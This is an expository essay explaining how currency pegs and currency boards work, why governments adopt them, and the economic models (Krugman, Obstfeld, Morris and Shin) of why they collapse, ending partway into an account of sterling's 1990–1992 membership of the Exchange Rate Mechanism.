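# Currency pegs and currency boards as commitments that collapse

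## What a currency peg promises and what it costs to keep

A currency peg is a government's public promise to hold its currency at a stated price in another currency, or within a stated band around it. A currency board is a stricter version, in which the law normally lets the authorities issue domestic money only against foreign currency they already own. Governments adopt pegs to keep inflation down and make trade with their neighbours more predictable, but they have often broken them. Svensson (1993), in *Fixed Exchange Rates as a Means to Price Stability*, counted eleven European currencies that came under speculative attack in the year to late spring 1993. By then governments had devalued or floated eight of them.

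An exchange rate is the price of one currency in another. Suppose a dollar costs 10 crowns in an invented country whose currency is the crown. If the price rises to 11 crowns, the crown has lost value, so imported fuel costs more at home and the country's exports are cheaper abroad. When a currency floats, buying and selling set the price, and the government promises nothing about it. When a currency is pegged, the central bank (the public institution that issues the currency) promises to trade at a stated price. It will sell a dollar to anyone who brings 10 crowns, so nobody has to pay 11.

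Most pegs let the exchange rate move within a band around the stated price. Under the Bretton Woods system, which tied the industrial countries' currencies to the US dollar from 1946 to 1971, members kept within 1% of a declared dollar price (Obstfeld 1995, *International Currency Experience*). The Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), which linked the currencies of European Community states from 1979, widened its margins to 15% for most members in August 1993, after speculative attacks. Inside the band the market can set the price, and the central bank has to act only when the price reaches an edge. A government can also change the stated price and keep the peg. This is called a realignment, and a realignment that makes the currency cheaper is called a devaluation.

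### Selling reserves and raising interest rates

People who doubt the promise bring their crowns to the central bank and ask for dollars. The bank pays out of its foreign reserves, the foreign-currency assets it can sell to buy back its own money. Reserves look small next to the foreign exchange market. Svensson put worldwide turnover at about $1,000 billion a day in the spring of 1992, when the central banks of the main industrial countries together held about $400 billion in reserves.

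That comparison makes the central bank's position look worse than it is. Turnover counts the same money many times over, nobody can sell the central bank more crowns than they own or can borrow, and a government with decent credit can borrow more reserves. In *The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates*, Obstfeld and Rogoff (1995) argued that the authorities of industrialised countries easily have the resources to beat virtually any private attack. They worried about the harm to the rest of the economy from using those resources when markets doubt that the government will go on using them.

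Much of that cost comes from the other defence, the interest-rate defence, in which the central bank raises the rate at which it lends crowns for short periods. This makes it expensive to borrow crowns in order to sell them, and it raises the return on holding them. The rate needed depends on how far investors expect the crown to fall. If a dollar loan earns 4% a year and investors expect the crown to lose 3% over the year, a crown loan has to pay about 7% before they will hold it. Under this relationship, which economists call interest parity, the home interest rate equals the foreign rate plus the expected loss on the currency.

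Raising interest rates to defend a peg also hurts people who have never speculated. Svensson observed that the harm varies from country to country. Households feel a rise sooner where most mortgages carry a floating rate than where rates are fixed for years. Weak banks may fail. A government that refinances its debt through large, frequent auctions of short-term bills, as Italy's did, pays the new rate almost at once. In a country already in recession, with unemployment rising, people have little patience for higher rates.

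### Why a pegged country gives up its own interest rate

Even when nobody doubts the peg, interest parity keeps the government from setting its own interest rate if money can move freely across the border. Suppose the dollar rate is 4%, the crown is pegged at 10 to the dollar, and the central bank wants to fight a recession by lending at 2%. Anyone can then borrow crowns at 2%, change them into dollars, lend the dollars at 4%, and change back at the same exchange rate a year later. The profit carries almost no risk, so everyone who can do this will, and the central bank loses reserves every day until it raises the rate back to 4%, forbids people to move money abroad, or lets the crown float. A country can therefore have any two of free capital movement, a fixed exchange rate and its own interest rate, but not all three.

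Goldstein and Neumeyer (2026), in *I Don't Want Your Dollars*, interpret the end of the Bretton Woods system as a series of speculative attacks on dollar parities between 1971 and 1973. They attribute the attacks to the incompatibility of fixed exchange rates and mobile capital with monetary policies that differed across countries.

When a country keeps its peg and lets capital move freely, it takes on the foreign interest rate, which often makes booms stronger and slumps deeper. In a boom, inflation may reach 6% while the interest rate stays at the foreign 4%, so borrowers repay less in real terms than they took out. In a slump, inflation may fall to zero, and borrowers then pay the full 4% in real terms. If investors start to suspect a devaluation, they demand a premium as well, just when the economy can least bear it. Svensson, who credits the argument to the economist Alan Walters, thought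 after the 1992 crises that it deserved more weight than economists had given it.

A peg also makes it harder for a country to make its goods cheaper when it needs to. Finland sent 13% of its exports to the Soviet Union before that trade collapsed in 1991. If the markka had been floating, it would have dropped and made Finnish goods cheaper overnight. Under the peg, they could become cheaper only through an internal devaluation, meaning lower wages and prices at home, which hardly ever fall easily. The government devalued the markka by 12% that November, found that this was too little, and let it float the following September.

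All of this is the keeping cost of a peg: what a government and its economy lose by holding it for one more period.

### Why a government would tie its own hands

Governments that peg their currencies despite these drawbacks usually do so because they do not trust themselves to manage the currency without a peg, or because they know the public does not trust them to.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the problem its standard form. In their simplest example, a government would rather that nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees there. But if people build anyway, the government's best choice is then to protect the houses, and everyone knows it. So people build, and the army's engineers put up the levees. Each of the government's choices was the best available at the time, but it had no way to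 commit itself in advance. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan to announce but no longer the best to carry out once people have acted.

Inflation works the same way. Macmillan's *Time Inconsistency and the Tradeoff Between Inflation and Unemployment*, a textbook appendix, presents a simple model in which workers and firms form an expectation of inflation, the central bank then chooses inflation, and the difference between the two determines unemployment. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose unemployment is 6% when inflation matches expectations, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point. Suppose also that the central bank scores its own performance as the unemployment rate plus one-twentieth of the square of inflation, where a lower score is better.

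If everyone expects zero inflation and the bank delivers zero, the score is 6. But the bank can do better by surprising people with 5% inflation, which lowers unemployment to 3.5% and adds 1.25 for inflation, giving a score of 4.75. The public can work this out too, so it expects 5% from the start. The bank then delivers 5%, unemployment stays at 6%, and the score is 7.25. Delivering zero inflation when everyone expects 5% would be worse, because unemployment would rise to 8.5%. In general, the bank ends up at an inflation rate of α/(2γ), where α is the effect of surprise inflation on unemployment (here 0.5) and γ is the weight the bank puts on inflation (here 0.05). Announcing zero inflation changes none of these quantities, so nobody has a reason to believe the announcement.

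Pegging to a low-inflation currency is one way to make a promise of low inflation credible. Anyone can check the exchange rate, so a broken promise is hard to hide, and monetary policy has no room for surprises while the peg holds. Giavazzi and Pagano (1988) modelled this for the European Monetary System, which included the ERM, in *The Advantage of Tying One's Hands*. In their model, a country with higher inflation than its partners cannot devalue until the next realignment, so its exporters lose profits. The government cares about those exporters, so it is less tempted to inflate. The public can see this penalty and expects less inflation, which lets the government lower inflation without having to fight high expectations. The gain is larger when realignments are rarer.

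Giavazzi and Pagano also found that a peg weakens a government's temptation to inflate without removing it, so the country loses a little competitiveness every year. Measured by labour costs, Danish goods became 9% more expensive relative to German ones between 1978 and 1986, and Italian goods 11%. Imports rise, reserves run down, and the country must eventually leave the system unless its partners let it devalue enough to regain its competitiveness. But if it can count on devaluations that large, the peg imposes much less discipline.

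A more basic objection is that a public that would not believe a government's promise of low inflation has no reason to believe its promise about the exchange rate, which it can break in an afternoon. The best reply is that breaking a peg brings visible humiliation, and perhaps the loss of the minister's job or the government's standing under a treaty, while letting inflation drift upwards does not. These losses, which exclude the economic effects of the new exchange rate, are called the exit cost. The larger the exit cost, the more credible the peg. Svensson, who had watched the Swedish krona fall in 1992, concluded that governments cannot easily import credibility and have to build it at home, through an independent central bank and sound budgets. He allowed that a peg may work well as a complement to these, as it seemed to in Austria and the Netherlands.

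### From adjustable pegs to another country's money

Governments that want more credibility than an ordinary peg gives can choose one that is harder to leave. The rules of Bretton Woods and the ERM allowed realignments. France devalued in 1957, 1958 and 1969, by between 11% and 17% each time, and remained a Bretton Woods member in good standing. A government loses little by devaluing when the rules permit it, and everyone in the market knows that it can.

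A currency board leaves the monetary authority little discretion. Enoch and Gulde (1998), in *Are Currency Boards a Cure for All Monetary Problems?*, name three elements: a fixed rate to an anchor currency, automatic convertibility, and a long-term commitment to the system. Ireland ran one from 1927 to 1979, with its pound fixed at one pound sterling. Ghosh (1998), in *Currency Boards*, found lower inflation in countries with boards than in countries with other pegs, even after accounting for the possibility that countries already inclined to low inflation are more likely to choose boards. But Hanke (2003) examined the laws and balance sheets of six supposed boards, including those of Argentina, Estonia and Hong Kong, and concluded that only Bosnia's deserved the name, since the other five still ran active monetary policies.

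A country can go further than a currency board and adopt another country's currency, as Panama has done with the US dollar. It then has no exchange rate to attack. To devalue, it would first have to introduce a new currency and persuade people to accept it.

### What happens inside a board when people sell

A currency board and an ordinary central bank differ in their balance sheets. The liability that matters is the monetary base, which is notes and coin plus the balances that commercial banks hold at the central bank. The assets are foreign reserves and domestic assets, the latter mostly government bonds and loans to banks. Suppose both institutions start with a base of 100 billion crowns, and the public then sells 10 billion crowns for dollars.

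| Billion crowns | Board, before | Board, after the sale | Central bank, before | Central bank, after the sale | Central bank, after buying bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign reserves | 105 | 95 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Domestic assets | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Monetary base | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 100 |

The board takes the 10 billion crowns out of circulation. Banks paid for the dollars out of their balances, so they have less left to settle payments with each other. They bid for what remains, and the overnight interest rate rises. The higher rate makes crowns more expensive to borrow and more attractive to hold, so selling slows without any official decision. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) relies on this mechanism to keep its own dollar inside its band. The board's cover has also risen slightly, from 105% to nearly 106%, so it could still pay for every crown if the public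 handed them all in.

An ordinary central bank can reverse the rise in interest rates by buying 10 billion crowns' worth of bonds from the banks, which puts the base back to 100. Economists call this sterilising. The bank cannot keep doing it, because two more rounds would use up the reserves, and with interest rates unchanged, sellers have no reason to stop. Svensson was unsurprised that very large sterilised interventions failed in 1992, because earlier research had found that they have little effect on exchange rates.

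So a board that obeys its own rules cannot run out of reserves, but its banking system is a weak point. The board backs the monetary base, while most of what people think of as their money is bank deposits. These may be several times larger than the base, and a bank can honour them only if it can get enough crowns. An ordinary central bank would lend them. Makinen (2004) points out in *A Currency Board as an Alternative to a Central Bank* that a board can neither lower interest rates in a financial crisis nor lend to banks to stop a run. The public may then have to choose between saving its banks and keeping its exchange rate, and a legislature can change the law that set up the board.

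### The speculator's bet

How high interest rates have to go depends on what speculators can gain from a devaluation. Suppose a speculator borrows 100 million crowns for a week and changes them into 10 million dollars at the pegged rate of 10 crowns. If the government devalues by 10%, so that a dollar costs 11 crowns, the dollars are worth 110 million crowns. The speculator repays the loan and keeps the difference. If the peg holds, the speculator changes the dollars back at 10 and loses the week's interest on the loan, minus the smaller amount of interest earned on the dollars.

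| Interest rate on crowns, per year | Interest for the week, million crowns | Profit if the government devalues, million crowns | Chance of devaluation at which the bet breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.29 | 9.71 | 3% |
| 100% | 1.92 | 8.08 | 19% |
| 500% | 9.62 | 0.38 | 96% |

An interest rate of 15% a year is punishing for a homeowner or a small firm. A speculator who borrows the currency for a week pays only about 0.3%, and the bet is worth taking if there is even one chance in thirty of a devaluation. Hardly anyone expects a government to raise the value of a currency under this kind of pressure, so the speculator has little to lose beyond the interest. Traders call this a one-way bet. Importers and pension funds can make it too, by buying their dollars a week early.

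At 500%, borrowing crowns for the same week costs nearly 10%, so only someone almost certain of the devaluation would do it. Sweden's central bank charged that rate for overnight money in September 1992. Even that rate is slightly too low if investors are sure of a 10% devaluation within the week, because by Svensson's arithmetic it takes 520% to match their expected gain. A speculator who expects the announcement tonight needs the crowns for only one night, which costs about 1.4% at 500%, so a one-in-seven chance of devaluation makes the bet worthwhile.

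The central bank can nearly always set an interest rate high enough to stop the selling of its currency, but banks, firms and the treasury borrow in the same market as speculators and must pay that rate too. Obstfeld (1994), in *The Logic of Currency Crises*, lists the ways a government can defend its currency, from borrowing reserves to cutting its deficit, and thinks they have some chance of success if the government follows them to the limit. But he argues that governments weigh the pain of a defence against the benefit and often conclude that it is not worth it. Investors know this, so they watch unemployment and the opinion polls as closely as the reserves to judge when the government will abandon the peg.

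## Why governments drop pegs they could still defend

Economists' standard explanation of why pegs collapse used to involve no decision by the government. In the model of Krugman (1979), the central bank keeps creating money, usually to cover a budget deficit, and sells its reserves to hold the exchange rate until none are left. This is a first-generation model, meaning one in which other policies steadily drain the reserves until the peg falls. Traders who foresee the collapse sell the currency before the reserves would otherwise run out, so the peg falls sooner. Obstfeld restated the model in a form simple enough to work through by hand.

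Suppose a central bank has a monetary base, M, of 100 billion crowns, backed by 50 billion in reserves and 50 billion in domestic assets, called domestic credit, C. Domestic credit grows at a rate μ of 10% a year whatever happens in the currency market. While the peg holds, the public wants only 100 billion crowns, so people exchange every extra crown for dollars at the central bank, and reserves shrink by as much as credit grows. Credit reaches 100 billion and reserves run out after ln(M/C)/μ years, or 6.9 years here.

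The peg falls well before the reserves would run out on their own. After it falls, credit keeps growing and the crown loses 10% of its value a year. By interest parity, the crown interest rate rises by ten points, and people want to hold fewer crowns because cash earns nothing. If η, which measures how strongly they react, is 2, each extra point of interest cuts the crowns they want by about 2%, and ten points cut them by 18%. If the reserves had already run out, people could not exchange the unwanted 18 billion crowns for dollars at the central bank. The price of a dollar would jump from 10 crowns to 12.2, and anyone who had bought dollars the day before would make 22% overnight.

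So traders buy the day before, other traders foresee this and buy earlier still, and the reasoning runs back to the date when the remaining reserves are exactly the 18 billion that people will want to exchange. That date is

T = ln(M/C)/μ − η,

which comes to 4.9 years here, two years earlier than the reserves would have run out by themselves. On that day the public takes the whole 18 billion at once, and the exchange rate does not jump at all.

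Robert Flood and Peter Garber, who simplified the model in 1984, gave a quick way to check the date of the attack. They calculated the shadow exchange rate, which is what a dollar would cost if traders took all the reserves today. In this example it is 8.24 crowns after three years, so anyone who paid the central bank 10 crowns for a dollar in a successful attack would lose money. After six years it would be 11.13, so traders would have done better to attack earlier. The attack comes at 4.9 years, when the shadow rate reaches 10 crowns. Flood and Garber also let credit grow unpredictably, which is more realistic. Then nobody knows the date, interest rates climb as reserves fall because the daily risk of collapse rises, and the currency does drop when the peg ends.

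The government's own policy makes a collapse like this certain from the beginning, and every trader behaves sensibly. It looks like a panic because reserves that had been shrinking slowly for years run out in an afternoon, possibly without any news that day.

### When the government can choose

Obstfeld thought this model a poor description of the European countries whose pegs broke in 1992 and 1993. It assumes that domestic credit grows by 10% a year while the reserves run out, and that the central bank does not react. In the example, the bank still owns 82 billion crowns' worth of domestic assets on the day of the attack. It could sell 20 billion crowns' worth. Buyers would get the crowns to pay for them by selling dollars to the central bank, which would raise its reserves by the same amount. The government could also borrow dollars abroad. Sweden did so in September 1992 but still let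 the krona float two months later.

A government can borrow to defend its peg only if lenders trust its finances. A country that cannot balance its budget therefore ends up roughly as Krugman's model describes, with deficits draining its reserves until the peg collapses. But a government with sound finances that drops its peg has decided that defending it would do too much harm.

In second-generation models, the government chooses whether to defend the peg, and market expectations change the cost of defending it. The peg has an escape clause, stated or not, under which the government keeps it only while defending it costs less than abandoning it. If people's fears can push the cost of defending above the cost of abandoning, a self-fulfilling attack is possible, in which a peg that would otherwise have lasted falls because people expect it to. Obstfeld's *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments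 Crises* (1986) had already argued that even a permanently viable peg may break down this way, but it assumed how the government would respond. In 1994 he derived the response from what the government wants, using two models in which fear raises the cost of defending through different channels.

Public debt is one reason governments drop pegs they could still defend. If a government must refinance its entire debt of 100 billion crowns this year and lenders expect a 10% devaluation, they will ask for about ten percentage points more interest. Holding the peg then requires about 10 billion crowns in extra taxes. Devaluing reduces the value of the crowns the government repays by roughly the same amount, which leaves taxpayers about where they would have been if lenders had not expected a devaluation. The expectation therefore gives the government a new reason to devalue. If lenders instead expect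 the peg to last, they ask for the foreign interest rate, the government gains little from devaluing, and the cost of abandoning the peg is enough to deter it. In both cases, lenders' expectations lead the government to do what they expected.

A government's exposure depends on how it has borrowed. If only 5 billion of the debt falls due this year, the same fear costs it half a billion. Obstfeld went further and advised governments to match everything they have to pay in the short run, including current spending, with what they will receive. They can also borrow in foreign currency, so that lenders need not fear a devaluation. In his model, borrowing enough this way to cover all payments due removes the bad outcome. Borrowing only a little can make it worse, because the government has less crown debt to devalue away and lenders come to expect a larger devaluation.

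### A worked example with wages

Obstfeld's other channel is wages. Workers and firms agree on wages one period ahead and raise them by as much as they expect the currency to fall, so that pay keeps its value. If the peg then holds, the country's goods become too expensive and output falls. The government can undo this by devaluing.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Gain in output when the price of a dollar rises by 1% more than wages | 1 |
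| π | Loss of currency value that people expected when they agreed wages | Depends on beliefs |
| u | This period's economic shock, where a positive number is bad news | Anywhere from −0.03 to 0.03, all equally likely |
| y* | How far above its normal level the government would like output to be | 0.01, or 1% |
| θ | Weight the government puts on a stable currency, relative to output | 0.15 |
| λ | Share of any shortfall in output that the government would cure if it devalued, equal to α²/(θ + α²) | 0.87 |
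| c | Exit cost | About 0.00045 |

If the government holds the peg, output falls short of what it wants by απ + u + y*. Its loss is half the square of that, so a shortfall twice as large hurts four times as much. If it devalues, it cures the share λ of the shortfall, accepts some inflation, and pays the exit cost. Comparing the two losses gives a rule. The government devalues when

(λ/2)(απ + u + y*)² > c.

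The left side is the government's gain from devaluing, which depends on π. In a period with no shock (u = 0), if people had expected the currency to lose 1.23%, the shortfall is 2.23% and the gain from devaluing is about 0.0002, less than half the exit cost, so the peg holds. If they had expected a loss of 4.55%, the shortfall is 5.55% and the gain is about 0.0013, which exceeds the exit cost, so the government devalues. The economy, the government and the exit cost are the same in both cases.

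Both expectations are consistent with people in the model forecasting as well as anyone could. Suppose they believe the government will devalue whenever the shock is worse than 0.0099. Shocks are that bad about 34% of the time, and the average devaluation is then 3.7%, so they expect to lose 1.23%. Once wages reflect that expectation, the government stops defending the peg at exactly 0.0099. The belief that it will devalue at any shock worse than −0.0234, which includes some good news, also proves correct, and the chance of devaluation is then 89% per period. Obstfeld printed an expected loss of 5.71% for this case, but his equation gives about 4.55%, and only the lower figure fits the exit cost that produces the first threshold.

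A third self-fulfilling belief is that the government is certain to devalue every period. People then expect to lose 6.7%, which makes the government want to devalue even after the best possible shock.

| What people believe the government will do | Chance of devaluation per period | Loss they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Devalue if the shock is worse than 0.0099 | 34% | 1.23% |
| Devalue if the shock is worse than −0.0234 | 89% | 4.55% |
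| Devalue whatever happens | 100% | 6.67% |

The 89% case is a balancing point that would probably not last. If people became slightly more fearful of devaluation, wages would rise, the government would devalue in response to slightly milder shocks, and the fear would grow until devaluation was certain. If they became slightly less fearful, the process would run in reverse until the probability of devaluation fell to 34%.

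A peg with a 34% chance of falling each period is fairly weak to start with, but solving Obstfeld's equations for other exit costs shows that beliefs can also bring down stronger pegs. He did not publish the ranges below, which come from putting his numbers into his equations. The exit cost has no natural unit, so the table also gives the one-period drop in output below target that would hurt the government as much.

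| Exit cost c | Equivalent shortfall in output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.00033 | Below 2.6% | The government devalues every period, whatever people believe |
| Between about 0.00033 and 0.00095 | 2.6% to 4.4% | Beliefs decide |
| Above about 0.00095 | Above 4.4% | The government never devalues, whatever people believe |

In the upper part of the middle range, from about 0.0007, the peg never falls if people expect it to hold, but devaluation is still certain if they expect it to fall.

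Whether a government faces several possible outcomes depends on the parameter values. Obstfeld acknowledged that θ = 0.15 describes a government fairly willing to abandon its peg, but added that less willing governments can also face several outcomes if the shocks follow a more complicated pattern. The exit cost can also change suddenly. He suggested that it may have done so in June 1992, when Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, the plan for a European single currency. Governments had been holding their pegs partly to qualify for the single currency, and once that project was in doubt, they had less to lose by abandoning them.

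He acknowledged that his models do not explain what moves people from one belief to another, and wondered why sterling's worst day in September 1992 was a Wednesday rather than the day before or after.

### Krugman's reply

Krugman (1996) accepted that governments weigh the advantages and disadvantages of keeping a peg, and his summary called this part of the new view "surely correct". But he denied that it made the timing of a crisis depend on market mood. In *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, he put the new theory into a small model and added steadily worsening conditions, which his own 1979 model had included and Obstfeld's had not.

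Invented numbers can illustrate his argument. Suppose a government would like its currency to be worth g% less than the peg allows. Its discomfort is g plus the percentage devaluation that traders expect in the coming year, since that expectation raises interest rates. It drops the peg when its discomfort reaches 10. If traders expect no devaluation, it keeps the peg until g reaches 10. If they expect a devaluation of g%, it drops the peg once g reaches 5. When g is between 5 and 10, the peg's survival seems to depend on what traders expect, as in Obstfeld's middle range.

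Now suppose g rises by one point a year and everyone knows it. In year 10 the peg falls even without an attack. In year 9 traders therefore expect to lose 10% within the year, so the discomfort is 9 plus 10, and the peg falls then. But if it falls in year 9, traders in year 8 expect a 9% loss, which is enough to make it fall in year 8. The same reasoning applies back to year 5, when the discomfort is 5 plus 6. In year 4 it would be 4 plus 5, and the government would hold the peg even if traders were sure it was about to fall. The attack therefore comes in year 5, the first year in which it can succeed, regardless of market sentiment.

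In the same example, the peg would have survived years 5 to 9 without the attack, but that is weak evidence that the crisis was self-fulfilling. A peg in Krugman's 1979 model would also last longer without an attack, even though its date of collapse is fully determined. Showing that a crisis was self-fulfilling requires evidence that an equally strong attack would have worked much earlier and that the country had been in the danger zone all that time.

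Conditions can worsen in many ways that do not show up in the reserves. Krugman listed inflation that stays higher than in partner countries, mounting debts, and a government that loses its majority or nears an election. Even steady unemployment becomes harder to bear as families use up their savings and their benefits run out.

He then relaxed the assumption that everyone knows the future. If g is as likely to fall as to rise next year, traders cannot reason back from a certain collapse. In the example, this narrows the range in which beliefs decide the outcome, but they still do so when g is between 5 and about 6.7. Above that, the peg must fall.

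Traders may also be unsure how stubborn the government is. Suppose it is equally likely to give up at a discomfort of 10 or of 16. Traders will attack when g reaches about 6.7. A weaker government yields. A stubborn one raises interest rates and keeps the peg, so traders learn that it is stubborn, and calm returns until g reaches 8. Krugman called these probing attacks, although traders in the model are only trying to make money, not to test the government. He thought Sweden fitted the pattern, having resisted one attack in September 1992 and given in to another in November.

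Finally he considered a trader large enough to matter, such as the hedge fund manager George Soros. The trader could bet against a currency in the danger zone and then sell it conspicuously. Others would sell too if they thought enough people would follow him, even if they didn't think he knew anything. If so, large traders would set off crises as soon as crises were possible, and the danger zone would shrink again.

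### Whether the reply works

Most economists who commented on Krugman's paper when it appeared did not accept its argument. Timothy Kehoe, writing in the same volume, pointed out that the backward reasoning works only if the strain of holding the peg today depends on what people expect tomorrow's exchange rate to be. In Obstfeld's wage model, the strain depends on what people earlier expected today's rate to be, so knowing that the peg will fall in year 10 does not add to the strain in year 9. Kehoe built a model with both kinds of expectation, in which the danger zone today is smaller, but still exists, if the peg is certain to collapse tomorrow. He did not claim to know which version was more realistic.

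In a comment printed alongside Kehoe's, Obstfeld made the related point that g can depend on expectations, whereas Krugman takes it as given. If unions expect a devaluation and win larger pay rises, the country's goods become more expensive and g rises. High interest rates caused by fear of a devaluation add to the debt, which also raises g. So the path along which conditions worsen depends on what people believed earlier, and more than one path is possible.

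He also thought that Krugman had attacked a position nobody held. In *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, Obstfeld (1995) had argued that the scope for several outcomes depends on how much speculation hurts the government, and that very good or very bad conditions usually leave only one. Krugman answered that he wrote his paper after hearing people claim that no fixed exchange rate was safe, however responsible the government.

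Obstfeld used banks to explain the cases between a secure peg and a doomed one. Some banks are strong enough to survive any run, and others are bound to fail. But a sound bank that has had some bad luck may fail only because its depositors panic, and public policy towards banks assumes that this happens. A country in an ordinary recession is in a similar position. Its economic figures will clearly worsen for a year or two, and they cannot show whether it would have recovered in time to keep the peg.

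Interest rates gave hardly any warning of the 1992 crises, although several economists, including Krugman, had predicted trouble. Krugman suspected that traders were short-sighted. Obstfeld's sharpest objection was that short-sighted traders could not do the backward reasoning that sets the date of the attack in Krugman's model. Krugman recognized this, but wrote that short-sightedness would undermine the self-fulfilling models just as much, because their traders also look ahead and price in the risk of an attack.

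Garber, who had helped to build the first-generation model, thought that data could never decide between it and the self-fulfilling models. The older model can use a change in what traders expect the government to do next to explain anything that a self-fulfilling model explains by a change of mood, and nobody can observe either change. He thought the new models were popular for political reasons, because they let officials blame speculators. Obstfeld replied that in his models governments are often to blame, since they ran up the debts that made an attack possible.

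Mexico's 1994 crisis shows how hard it is to tell whether bad luck and policy or a self-fulfilling panic caused a collapse. After an assassin killed the ruling party's presidential candidate that year, the government replaced most of its peso debt with short-term bonds tied to the dollar, which were cheaper to issue. It devalued in December. Investors then doubted that it would honour the dollar bonds in full, and at the next three auctions it sold $143 million of the $1.5 billion it offered. Kehoe thought that the devaluation followed from a run of bad luck and a gamble that it would end, but that the failed auctions were a self-fulfilling panic. If investors had not feared a default, he argued, the government could have refinanced the bonds and would have had no reason to default. Garber found from daily records that foreigners sold few Mexican securities in the months before the collapse,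 or even after it. He said that the run on the peso was led by large Mexican banks and other insiders, who were the most likely to know of trouble.

Krugman and Obstfeld both accept that, under some range of conditions, a peg would fall if attacked but might survive if left alone. Krugman thinks this range is narrow and that countries rarely stay in it for long, while Obstfeld thinks ordinary recessions can put a country there. The models cannot settle this because the width of the range depends on the numbers put into them, and the cost of abandoning the peg is the hardest of those numbers to measure.

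### Traders who see slightly different things

Neither side had explained what starts an attack on a particular day. By most accounts, traders could have broken the European pegs for at least two years before they did. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, traced the puzzle to the standard but unexamined assumption that all traders see exactly the same facts and all know that they do.

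In one model of currency attacks, the economy's strength is a number between 0 and 1. Many traders each choose whether to sell a fixed amount of the currency, at a cost. The government drops the peg if enough of them sell, and the stronger the economy, the more traders must sell. In an invented example, a successful attack cuts the currency's value by 20% when strength is 0, and this loss shrinks steadily to zero as strength rises to 1. Selling costs 2%. The government drops the peg even if nobody sells when strength is below 0.2. Above that, it does so only if the share of traders selling is at least the strength minus 0.2.

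| Strength of the economy | What happens if everyone knows the strength exactly |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | The peg falls even if nobody sells |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | The peg falls if traders expect it to, and holds if they do not |
| Above 0.9 | Nobody sells, because the fall would not cover the 2% cost |

Suppose that each trader sees the strength with a small error, at most 0.01 either way. A trader who sees 0.20 thinks the peg is about as likely as not to fall anyway. He would gain about 16% and risks 2%, so he sells whatever the others do. A trader who sees slightly more than 0.20 knows that many others see 0.20 or less and will sell, and that very few sellers are needed to break the peg there, so he sells too. The same reasoning then applies to traders who see slightly higher values, and so on upwards. Meanwhile, traders who see more than 0.91 will never sell. Those who see slightly less cannot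 count on enough others selling, so they hold back too, and this reasoning continues downwards. The two lines of reasoning meet at a single number, about 0.77 with these figures, and the peg falls if the strength is below that number and holds if it is above.

What traders know about each other matters most. A trader who sees 0.50 knows that the economy is not hopeless and that everyone else knows this too. He can repeat "everyone knows that everyone knows" for fifteen rounds, but the sixteenth is no longer true because the possible errors have added up to 0.3. So a peg can fall even when every trader believes the economy is sound enough to support it. For the same reason, Morris and Shin thought that an attack may be triggered by news that contains no information about the economy but that people read in slightly different ways.

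The borderline below which traders attack a peg depends on the cost of selling and the amount of hot money, meaning funds that move quickly between countries in search of a profit, as well as on the economy. A trader who sees exactly the borderline figure doesn't know whether most others are more or less worried than he is. At a borderline of 0.77, breaking the peg takes 57% of traders, so he puts the chance of collapse at 43%. The currency would lose 4.6% in a collapse, so his expected gain is 2%, which just covers the cost of selling. If that cost doubles to 4%, the borderline drops to 0.64 and more pegs survive. If traders have twice as much hot money, half as many of them can break the peg, so the borderline rises to 0.85 and some countries that were safe no longer are.

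In Morris and Shin's equations, the borderline trader's odds of a collapse depend on how many traders it takes to break the peg, as in the example, so the amount of hot money matters however precise traders' information is. They wrote that hot money stops mattering when information is very precise, but they reached that conclusion by giving the borderline trader even odds. Their point about taxes on currency trading still holds. A small tax deters traders when the currency would fall only a little, but does almost nothing when they expect it to fall a long way, which is when a government would most want the help.

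*Speculative Attacks* (Heinemann and Illing, 2000) showed that the single outcome holds for a wider class of errors than the one Morris and Shin chose, even if traders watch irrelevant events for hints about what the others will do. But traders must get their information privately. Suppose the central bank truthfully announces that the economy's strength is between 0.4 and 0.8, and everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. No trader can now suspect that another thinks the peg is hopeless or too strong to be worth attacking, so neither chain of reasoning can start. Whether the peg falls then depends on whether traders expect it to.

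The prominent public announcements that Morris and Shin recommended to governments, so that everybody knows that everybody knows the economy is sound, can backfire. An announcement that strength is above 0.9 would deter an attack. But a government whose true strength is 0.8 would have kept its peg by staying silent, and publishing that figure would make the peg depend again on what traders expect of each other.

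## Sterling in the Exchange Rate Mechanism, 1990–1992

Britain took the pound into the Exchange Rate Mechanism in October 1990 and withdrew it on 16 September 1992, soon known as Black Wednesday. The Treasury released its officials' post-mortems in 2005, so readers can compare Obstfeld's description of a government weighing its options with what ministers and officials were thinking.

The ERM began with eight members. Governments agreed a central rate for every pair of currencies, and most currencies could move 2.25% either side of it. If the franc fell to its limit against the German mark, the French and German central banks both had to buy francs. The burden was still unequal. The mark had the best record on inflation, and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, set interest rates to suit Germany. The other members had to keep their rates in line with Germany's or lose reserves.

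### Why Britain joined at 2.95 marks

British governments had struggled for years to keep inflation down. Budd (2005), in *Black Wednesday*, counted three peaks after 1972, at about 30%, 20% and 10%. The first remedy was to set targets for the growth of the money supply, an approach that Alan Budd, the Treasury's chief economic adviser from 1991 to 1997, had supported enthusiastically. The Treasury missed the targets and could not tell reliably what the misses meant for prices. Nigel Lawson, who became chancellor of the exchequer (the finance minister) in 1983, then tried holding the pound near 3 marks in 1987 and 1988, which required him to cut interest rates during a boom. Inflation rose sharply, and by October 1989 the interest rate was 15%.

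Lawson had wanted to join the ERM in 1985. According to OMFIF's *Treasury documents reveal warnings on UK exchange rate mishaps* (2023), Frank Cassell and other Treasury officials were wary because Britain had found it hard to hold a fixed rate after the war, and they sent him a paper on coping with pressure on the pound inside the system. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, vetoed entry twelve days later. She gave way in October 1990, when John Major was chancellor. Brown (2005) reports in *Wednesday 16 September 1992* that Treasury official Stephen Davies, in a 1993 post-mortem, attributed her change of mind to "her own increasing political weakness". In return for joining, she demanded a one-point cut in interest rates, so Britain adopted an external constraint on inflation and loosened its own policy on the same day, with inflation at 10.9%.

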